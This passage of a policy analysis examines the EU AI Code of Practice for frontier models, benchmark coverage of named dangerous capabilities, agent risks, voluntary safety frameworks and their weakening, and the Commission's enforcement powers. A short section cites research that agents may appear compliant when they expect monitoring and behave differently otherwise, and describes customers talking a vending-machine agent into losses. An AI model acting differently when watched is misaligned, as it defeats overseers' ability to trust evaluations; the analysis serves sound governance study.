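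A company that followed the required process and still missed the risk is in a better position, because it seems to have kept the Code. Measure 2.1 requires companies to identify the four specified risks and those "obtained through the following process". Commitment 2 refers more broadly to identifying "the systemic risks stemming from the model", which might suggest that any missed risk is a breach, but Measure 2.1 spells out what the commitment requires.

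The developer may still be held responsible for missing the danger under Article 55, which doesn't mention this process, if other evidence shows that a competent developer would have found it.

The Code and Article 55 differ less than they seem to, though. The Code repeatedly asks for "appropriate" measures, and its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Evidence that a search was too shallow for Article 55 will often also show that it was not appropriate under the Code. Their requirements differ mainly where the Code gives companies a real choice, as with the acceptance criteria, or where a reasonable search under the Code omits something the law covers.

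The hardest case is a danger that no reasonable search would have found. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out the Act's definition, which requires a significant impact on the EU market due either to the models' reach or to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". On a strict reading, foreseeability matters only for the second alternative, so a very widely used model could pose a systemic risk that nobody was able to foresee. But a company can't assess a danger it has no way of knowing about, so a court would probably expect only reasonable efforts until the company discovers the danger. After that, both the Code and Article 55 require it to act.

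### Do existing tests cover the capabilities that the Code names?

A search for risks depends on the quality of its tests. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how far public benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. They reviewed documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these developers use, selected five that seemed relevant to safety, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

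Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and the researchers compared these labels with those from three AI models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to sort all the questions. The table gives the results for capabilities, with each count as a share of all questions.

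| Capability named in the Code | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing text, images, audio and other media | 9,502 | 4.9% |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 0.44% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.33% |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 0.14% |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 | 0.10% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 0.09% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.016% |
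| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 | 0.009% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.006% |
| Operating autonomously | 5 | 0.003% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research and development | 0 | 0% |

Only 6% of the questions related to any of these capabilities, and even that figure overstates the coverage. Most of the questions in the top row describe an image or diagram in words, so they don't test whether a model can handle images. The benchmarks concentrated instead on propensities, above all the tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, which more than 100,000 questions related to. Many of these were ordinary exam questions, which counted because a wrong answer to a factual question can look like a hallucination.

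The smallest numbers are not very reliable. Gemini missed about a quarter of the capability labels that experts had assigned in the sample, so some of the zeros could be mistakes, although the shares would remain tiny even if the true counts were several times higher. The choice of benchmarks matters more than these errors. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which are the most likely place to find evidence about a model's skill at AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biological tests, although their own review showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. The study shows that a company can't meet the Code with general public benchmarks alone. It doesn't show that companies fail to test for dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't cover developers' private tests.

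The study covers 13 of the 14 capabilities in the final Code, omitting the capacity to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. A study of this kind can only measure coverage of capabilities that somebody has already named. To identify other capabilities, companies depend on open-ended testing and on what they learn after release.

### Why AI agents are harder to assess

The Code's method is harder to apply to agents because much of their risk depends on where they work and for how long. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) still judge the Code fairly favourably. The Code lists several sources of risk typical of agents, such as adaptive learning and collusion between AI systems. It also requires companies to test models with the tools and supporting software they will have in use. A developer might have to let an agent handle customer requests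 for a long period and check whether it starts to pursue its goal in harmful ways.

They see three weaknesses. Many safeguards work best against a single harmful request or action and are less useful when an agent slips into a bad strategy over a long task. Some failures emerge only when several agents interact. Outside evaluators examine a model at set intervals, so they may miss misuse that happens between evaluations or consists of a series of harmless-looking tasks.

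Gardhouse and colleagues' main illustration is an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version did better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. They argue that the researchers could not have anticipated the tricks customers would use. The losses were trivial, and the case involved no systemic risk. But a developer that sells its model to thousands of companies knows even less about how each of them will use it.

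The criticism of intervals is a little harsh, since the Code also requires continuous monitoring, but that monitoring is uneven. A signatory must monitor the model inside any agent product it runs itself. When another company builds the agent, the signatory depends largely on feedback, incident reports and whatever else it can observe from outside. New pathways are therefore most likely to escape notice in products the signatory doesn't control.

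Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise, which also limits what testing can show. The Code addresses this by requiring techniques that minimise deception during evaluations, but the requirement can only be as effective as the best techniques available.

### The biology model outside the rules

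The Code's search doesn't help if a model is outside the Code's scope. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. The smallest version is free to download, but the two larger ones are available only through the developer's service, which filters for safety.

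Qureshi and colleagues break a biological attack down into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. This part of the argument is fairly speculative. The ratings are subjective, no experiment supports them, and Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger.

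The legal part is stronger. A model can have systemic risk under the Act only if it is a general-purpose model, which requires "significant generality". The Act doesn't define that term, but one recital suggests that it covers a model with at least a billion parameters that was trained on a large amount of data. Even the smallest ESM3 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, would qualify. But the Commission's guidelines add an indicative criterion that training took more than 10^23 computing operations and that the model can generate language, whereas ESM3 produces proteins. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose.

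The threshold for systemic risk is another obstacle. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3 at roughly a tenth of that. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the Act's criteria for doing so include biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that the legislators had such models in mind. But the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose.

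Qureshi and colleagues recommend that it do so and then revise its guidelines, which are not binding, so it can change them alone. They also consider amending the Act so that a specialised model can count as having systemic risk, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls. Designation would be the quickest route, though a company could object that a model which handles only proteins is not "general-purpose" in the ordinary sense.

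The gap is smaller if a frontier language model uses ESM3 as a tool. The Code lists access to tools, "including other AI models/systems", among the sources of risk, so a signatory has to consider what its model could do with a protein-design tool. But nobody has that duty when an expert uses ESM3 directly.

### The dispute over the list of four

The drafters shortened the list of compulsory risks over successive drafts. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, they had moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of additional risks that companies only had to consider. Civil society groups complained that the Code was marginalising rights. The final version partly addressed their complaint by making the open search for risks compulsory and naming fundamental rights as one of its five starting points.

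Risks to rights still have a lower status than the four specified risks. A company must assess cyber offence even if it believes that its model poses no systemic cyber risk, but it must treat discrimination as a systemic risk only if it finds that discrimination meets the definition. For the four specified risks, the company must also set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. This flexibility makes sense for harms that are hard to measure, but it also makes those harms easier to play down.

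The chairs base their case for a short list on the Act. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they explain that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies because the Act's core requirement for a systemic risk is that it be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They asked the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only such risks. A much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants, so a chapter about the frontier isn't the obvious place to address discrimination, and data protection and equality law apply to it anyway.

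Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticize the Act's definition of systemic risk. They see no good reason why discrimination or false information on a large scale should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. If employers and banks all build on the same biased model, its errors spread across hiring and lending even if the model is not among the most advanced. Financial regulators learned to look at how institutions affect one another, but the Act concentrates on what a single model can do. They think the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, handles this better because it expressly lists negative effects on fundamental rights among the systemic risks that platforms must assess.

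If the chairs are right, legislators would mostly have to provide the remedy, since a code can't extend the Act's definition. But their argument doesn't fully explain their own list. Weaker models can manipulate people too, yet harmful manipulation is one of the four listed risks, presumably because more capable models would be much better at it. A company could make a similar argument about discrimination if a highly capable model were to make millions of decisions with little human review. The Code requires the company to consider that possibility for its own model, but also lets it make the first judgement on whether the risk is systemic.

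## Do developers keep to voluntary codes in practice?

The EU Code leaves many judgements to companies, so its value depends on how they behave when nobody is watching closely. There is little evidence of this yet for AI developers, because research mostly covers what they publish and promise. The best evidence on conduct under a voluntary code comes from the chemical industry.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

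American chemical companies set up Responsible Care in October 1989, after accidents such as the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, had turned the public against the whole industry. Their trade association required every member to adopt the program's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Like the EU Code, Responsible Care prescribed processes and let companies set their own targets. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

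King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured companies' behaviour using the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this test could only detect an effect from companies that joined or left after the programme began. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress under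 the code even if the code had contributed nothing.

Later research found more mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed plants until 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of company that joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants, but in a companion study they found that it reduced accidents. The code may have worked for accidents but not for pollution, perhaps because an accident harms the company itself and is hard to hide.

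Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) discusses adverse selection, the tendency of poor performers to join, as one of the main obstacles to such programmes. The industry responded to the criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, concludes that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance and outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of regulation.

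### What companies disclosed about the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and accepted only evidence the companies themselves had published, so their study measures disclosed behaviour.

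The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area named in the commitments.

These scores can be too low or too high. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, although only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. Companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for watermarking them. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments were vague.

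A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, whereas King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore doesn't show whether the company did anything because of its promise. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have spread good practice, but its members are also large developers with more to disclose.

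### Who published a safety framework, and what is in it?

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found frameworks from twelve companies and named six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none.

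Stelling and colleagues mainly assessed the content of the twelve frameworks, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the low scores don't mean that the companies broke their promises. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods. The scores involve judgement, and the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

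Developers also don't reliably do what their frameworks say. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results.

### Do the frameworks look for unlisted risks?

Commitments to look for previously unknown risks before release were among the weakest results in the assessment. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on this measure, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of these companies described a process for finding such risks.

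Most frameworks cover two to four areas of risk, typically drawn from the four that the EU Code specifies. Google DeepMind's covers all four. Few companies explain why they leave other risks out, but Cohere says it excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating models because the research on them is immature. Under this approach, a company adds a danger to its framework only after others have studied it well, though it could defend this as a refusal to speculate.

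The frameworks do slightly better on risks that emerge after release. Meta's allows for "entirely new risk domains" and commits the company to design new tests for threats it identifies with experts. However, this process starts late, only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario. In its first framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. According to Stelling and colleagues, the later version has no equivalent.

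All of this concerns written commitments. A company may search for unknown risks without promising to, and the EU Code now requires its signatories to search for them even if their public frameworks don't mention it.

### How developers changed their own frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. It too examined the content of the frameworks, and how openly companies describe changes to it. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If 173 entirely new commitments are also counted, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes.

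The table shows the main revisions of 2025 and 2026. The "weakened" column includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere. The last column gives the share of changes that a reader could not clearly identify from the company's own account of the revision.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
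| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account |

Across all revisions with a published account, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the changes from that account, though the company had at least mentioned the general topic for about half of these. Readers could not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This difference nearly disappears if mentioning the topic counts as announcing the change, so it is weak evidence that companies hide bad news. Zhu was the only human coder and relied heavily on Claude models made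 by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision attracted the most criticism. It dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic argued at length that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. The revision also removed a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. This change matters more for novel risks, but Anthropic did not mention it in its explanation.

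OpenAI had used a similar argument about competitors in 2025. Its second framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, and OpenAI announced this openly in the changelog. Google DeepMind was less clear about its changes. One of its thresholds had applied to models that sped up AI research to, for example, twice the pace of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 dropped the figure and the dates, while Google DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened" in the announcement. But it also strengthened its framework by extending it to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use.

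xAI gave no reasons for its changes. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and committed it to outside testing of its safeguards. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework of August contained neither the thresholds nor the commitment. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. But if a company can rewrite a threshold after crossing it, the threshold offers little protection against a capability that arrives sooner than expected.

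*Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their commitments in September 2026, when their chief executives promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. It links that month's concerns to an unexpected July incident involving OpenAI's agents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a broader reason, that the industry must slow down improvements to its most capable models. Both companies have begun to act on the promise. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received such access. OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November, though it can still redact their reports and ask for delays.

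### Do signatories of the EU Code behave better?

There seems to be no public audit of whether signatories follow the EU Code. They send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, while outsiders mostly see what the companies choose or are legally required to publish. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Index*, in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. It mixes all three kinds of evidence: whether companies publish documents, what the documents contain, and how the companies behave. On a scale up to 4.3, the full signatories Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) scored highest. Mistral, also a full signatory, came last with 0.33, behind three companies that have not signed: Meta (1.32), Alibaba (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47). xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, scored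 0.65.

Signing the Code is therefore not a reliable sign of good practice. If anything, the Index overstates the link between the two, because signing is itself one of its indicators. But Mistral's result doesn't show that it broke the Code. Mistral did not answer the Index's survey, and the Code requires a framework only from developers of models with systemic risk. Those developers can give the framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full.

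The experts also found weaknesses at companies near the top. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use" of the model. The EU Code may allow that, since it requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market.

### Good practice or cover?

On a favourable reading, voluntary codes work even without penalties because companies learn from one another, new norms take hold, and laggards are embarrassed in front of their peers. A code also gives regulators and the public a standard for judging companies' conduct. The research on AI frameworks supports this last point, since researchers could show that xAI and Anthropic had weakened promises only because the companies had written them down.

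One criticism of voluntary codes is that they attract companies that want protection. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. King and Lenox say such a code may be a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike and lets a member point to common practice after an accident. Four leading AI developers partly fit this description. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

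The top three companies in the Index signed the EU Code, while DeepSeek, near the bottom, did not, so in AI the evidence does not support the claim that the worst companies rush to sign. The evidence is stronger for the other half of the critical reading, that companies loosen their promises when these become inconvenient. Signing has not prevented this. Yet Meta, which refused to sign, added more new commitments in 2026 than any other developer Zhu studied. It may have been preparing for California's law or catching up with competitors' frameworks, but we can't determine which from the published texts.

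The EU Code also differs from Responsible Care in having a regulator behind it. King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with self-regulation in American nuclear power, which the researcher Joseph Rees considered highly successful. The nuclear industry's body could report a badly run plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered one shutdown after such a report. The White House and Seoul commitments resemble the chemical programme, but the EU Code could come to resemble the nuclear one if the AI Office uses its powers.

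To find out, researchers would need data on both signatories and non-signatories, like the emissions register that King and Lenox used. Serious-incident reports could provide some of it, since non-signatories must file them too, but the Act does not require the AI Office to publish them.

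## When may a regulator demand more than the code asks?

The European Commission can order a signatory to go beyond the EU Code, even if the company has kept every commitment in it. But before ordering a safeguard against a severe novel risk, the Commission must test the model and find good reason for concern. American state regulators can penalise a developer for departing from its own safety framework, but the new state laws on frontier AI don't let them add a safeguard to that framework.

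Only the Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a research note from the European Parliament. National authorities can only ask it to step in. The table lists its main powers, roughly in the order it would use them.

| Power | What the Commission needs first | Must it suspect a breach of the Act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
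| Request information (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess compliance | No |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Too little information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | No |
| Require compliance measures (Article 93) | A shortfall under Article 53 or 54 | Yes |
| Require mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk | No |
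| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | Not specified |
| Order interim measures (Implementing Regulation 2026/1755) | Urgency, because of a risk of serious damage | Yes, at first sight |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | Intent or negligence, and a hearing for the company | Yes, or a failure to cooperate |

None of these conditions mentions the EU Code, and nothing in this part of the Act exempts signatories. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice", so adherence is only one of the things it checks.

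### From an alert to an evaluation

Most cases will probably begin informally. The European Commission's online FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office may use its formal powers when those talks are not sufficient.

A formal case could start with the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant articles as they now stand. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it doesn't have to accuse anyone of breaking the Act or the Code, so alerts are well suited to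 novel risks. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office, but they must name the provision they think the developer has infringed.

The Commission can act without an alert and doesn't have to act when it receives one. According to MLex's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the first year of the rules, before it could use its full investigative powers.

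The next step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. It can therefore ask about a danger that the Code never mentions, for example what a company's own tests have revealed about it. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own". The Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 and was still assessing the replies in early December, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

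Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to check compliance when the company's answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The second ground requires neither a suspected violation nor an earlier request for information.

### How deep the evaluators can look

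The Act describes what evaluators may see only briefly, mentioning programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Under the new rules, the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a company can't satisfy the request with a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised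 outside evaluators similar access, but a company that refuses it to the Commission risks a fine.

The main limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A company could object if the Commission demanded its model weights merely to check how a chatbot answers ordinary questions.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward, because the organisations best able to test frontier models often work with the companies that build them. A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically exclude them. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without a call for applications. A company may object to an expert,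 but the objection is grounds for dismissing the expert only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

### Ordering a safeguard that the Code lacks

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a developer take measures where necessary and appropriate, but it can fine one that fails to comply.

The first kind of measure doesn't cover the duties on systemic risk. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission require steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the systemic risk duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the power to request measures as available when the AI Office identifies non-compliance,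 but that description is too broad for these duties. The Commission can't order a developer to comply simply because it concludes that the developer assessed its risks badly. The omission may have been an oversight, but the legislators left it in place when they amended the Act in July 2026.

For systemic risks, the Commission has to use the second kind of measure, mitigation, which it can require when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. This condition depends on how dangerous the model is, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the company did anything wrong.

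Suppose that public authorities across Europe come to rely on one model, and its invented facts gradually corrupt their records. The developer has followed the Code and made a reasonable search for risks. The scientific panel alerts the AI Office, which evaluates the model and finds that the errors are frequent and hard to spot. The Commission could then require the developer to make the model flag claims that it can't support, even though the Code contains no such measure. The developer's earlier efforts would not be a defence, but they might help it argue for a milder measure. Its better argument would be that the risk isn't systemic, since the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

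A developer might also point to Article 82, which expressly lets national authorities require corrective measures for high-risk AI systems even when they comply with the Act. The Act has no equally explicit rule for general-purpose models, so perhaps the legislators meant Article 93 only for companies that have broken the law. This seems to me a weak reading of the text, because Article 93's mitigation power has its own condition, which doesn't include a violation.

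The dispute may rarely matter in practice. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so a company that ignored a serious risk after an evaluation exposed it would probably be in breach anyway.

The third kind of measure is to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 attaches no further condition to this, so on a literal reading the Commission could have a model taken off the market without evaluating it. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence as for mitigation, because withdrawal is much harsher. Withdrawal would achieve little once thousands of people have downloaded the model's weights.

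### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may invite the company to a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, access or measures. Before an evaluation, for instance, the two sides might discuss the company's internal tests and safeguards. The AI Office doesn't have to hold a dialogue, even if the company asks for one.

If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate the risk during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies offer remedies to settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. The Commission gets a safeguard sooner this way than it would through a contested order.

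Commitments of this kind can go well beyond the Code. In *Alrosa* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice accepted that companies offering commitments may concede more than the Commission could have imposed on them. If the Court applied the same reasoning to the AI Act, a developer could bind itself to a safeguard against a risk that only just meets the definition of systemic risk, or perhaps doesn't meet it.

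It is less clear what happens if the company breaks its commitments. Competition law expressly allows fines for breaking binding commitments. Article 101 of the AI Act allows them for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a company could argue that the Commission never requested what the company itself had offered. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can at least reopen closed proceedings if a company doesn't respect its binding commitments. It can also reopen them if the model's systemic risks change significantly, so a settlement doesn't rule out further action when a new risk emerges.

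### Urgent cases

The Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only when a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act makes the case urgent. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

This last requirement makes the emergency power harder to use against a novel risk than the slower mitigation power. If a signatory has followed the Code and nobody could have foreseen the danger, the Commission may struggle to identify an infringement, however urgent the danger is. It would then have to evaluate the model quickly and require mitigation, or restrict the model under Article 93.

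A company could also challenge the interim power itself. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. It doesn't mention interim measures for general-purpose models, and under EU law an implementing act can't add essential new powers to the law it implements. The Commission could reply that interim measures are an ordinary part of such proceedings and that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. No court has ruled on this.

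### How a company defends itself

The Commission can use its other powers without opening formal proceedings, but it will normally open them if it is considering a fine. It must then send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be at most 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission can extend a deadline if the company gives good reasons, and can ignore anything that arrives late.

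The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full, unredacted file, and they may not tell the company what they learn. Even they have no right to see the Commission's or the scientific panel's internal documents. The company could therefore find it hard to learn why the panel thought a new risk was serious, unless the Commission uses that material to prove its case.

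Opinions on these rules differed when the Commission published its draft in March 2026. The law firm CMS, in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), drew attention to the broad access powers and the "tightly structured defence rights". Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, supported many of the provisions and recommended seven improvements.

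Under Article 94, a company facing an order under Article 93 has different protections, which come from the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, but it can skip the response period in urgent cases. A developer could therefore have less time to argue against a recall than against a fine.

The Commission has more time. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after the conduct stops if it was continuing. Each investigative step, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend that limit. The rules set no deadline for finishing an investigation.

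### Fines, and what following the Code is worth

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Above €500 million in turnover, the 3% figure applies, and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a developer with €100 million a year. Elsewhere, the Act limits fines on small companies to the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule.

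The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules, mishandling an information request, ignoring a measure and refusing access to a model. Christoph instead gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to answer information requests or deny access, but this tier is not in the official text.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so following the Code helps much more against a fine than against a mitigation order. A developer that searched carefully and missed an obscure danger can argue that it was not negligent, although who must prove what is a separate question. It can no longer argue this once it knows about the danger. If the Commission then requires a safeguard and the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it for refusing.

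Code commitments also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 obliges the Commission to take them into account, without specifying how. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that it "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the company has implemented them in line with the Code, so signing alone shouldn't reduce a fine. The Act's wording would even allow the Commission to count a broken commitment against a company, for instance as evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

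The company can take the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Older models

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The deadline depends on the model, so a developer may have the extra time for only some of its models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to work out which of their models the AI Office can already act on and to document their reasoning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the transition covers an older model for its whole life, and developers don't have to retrain such a model if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

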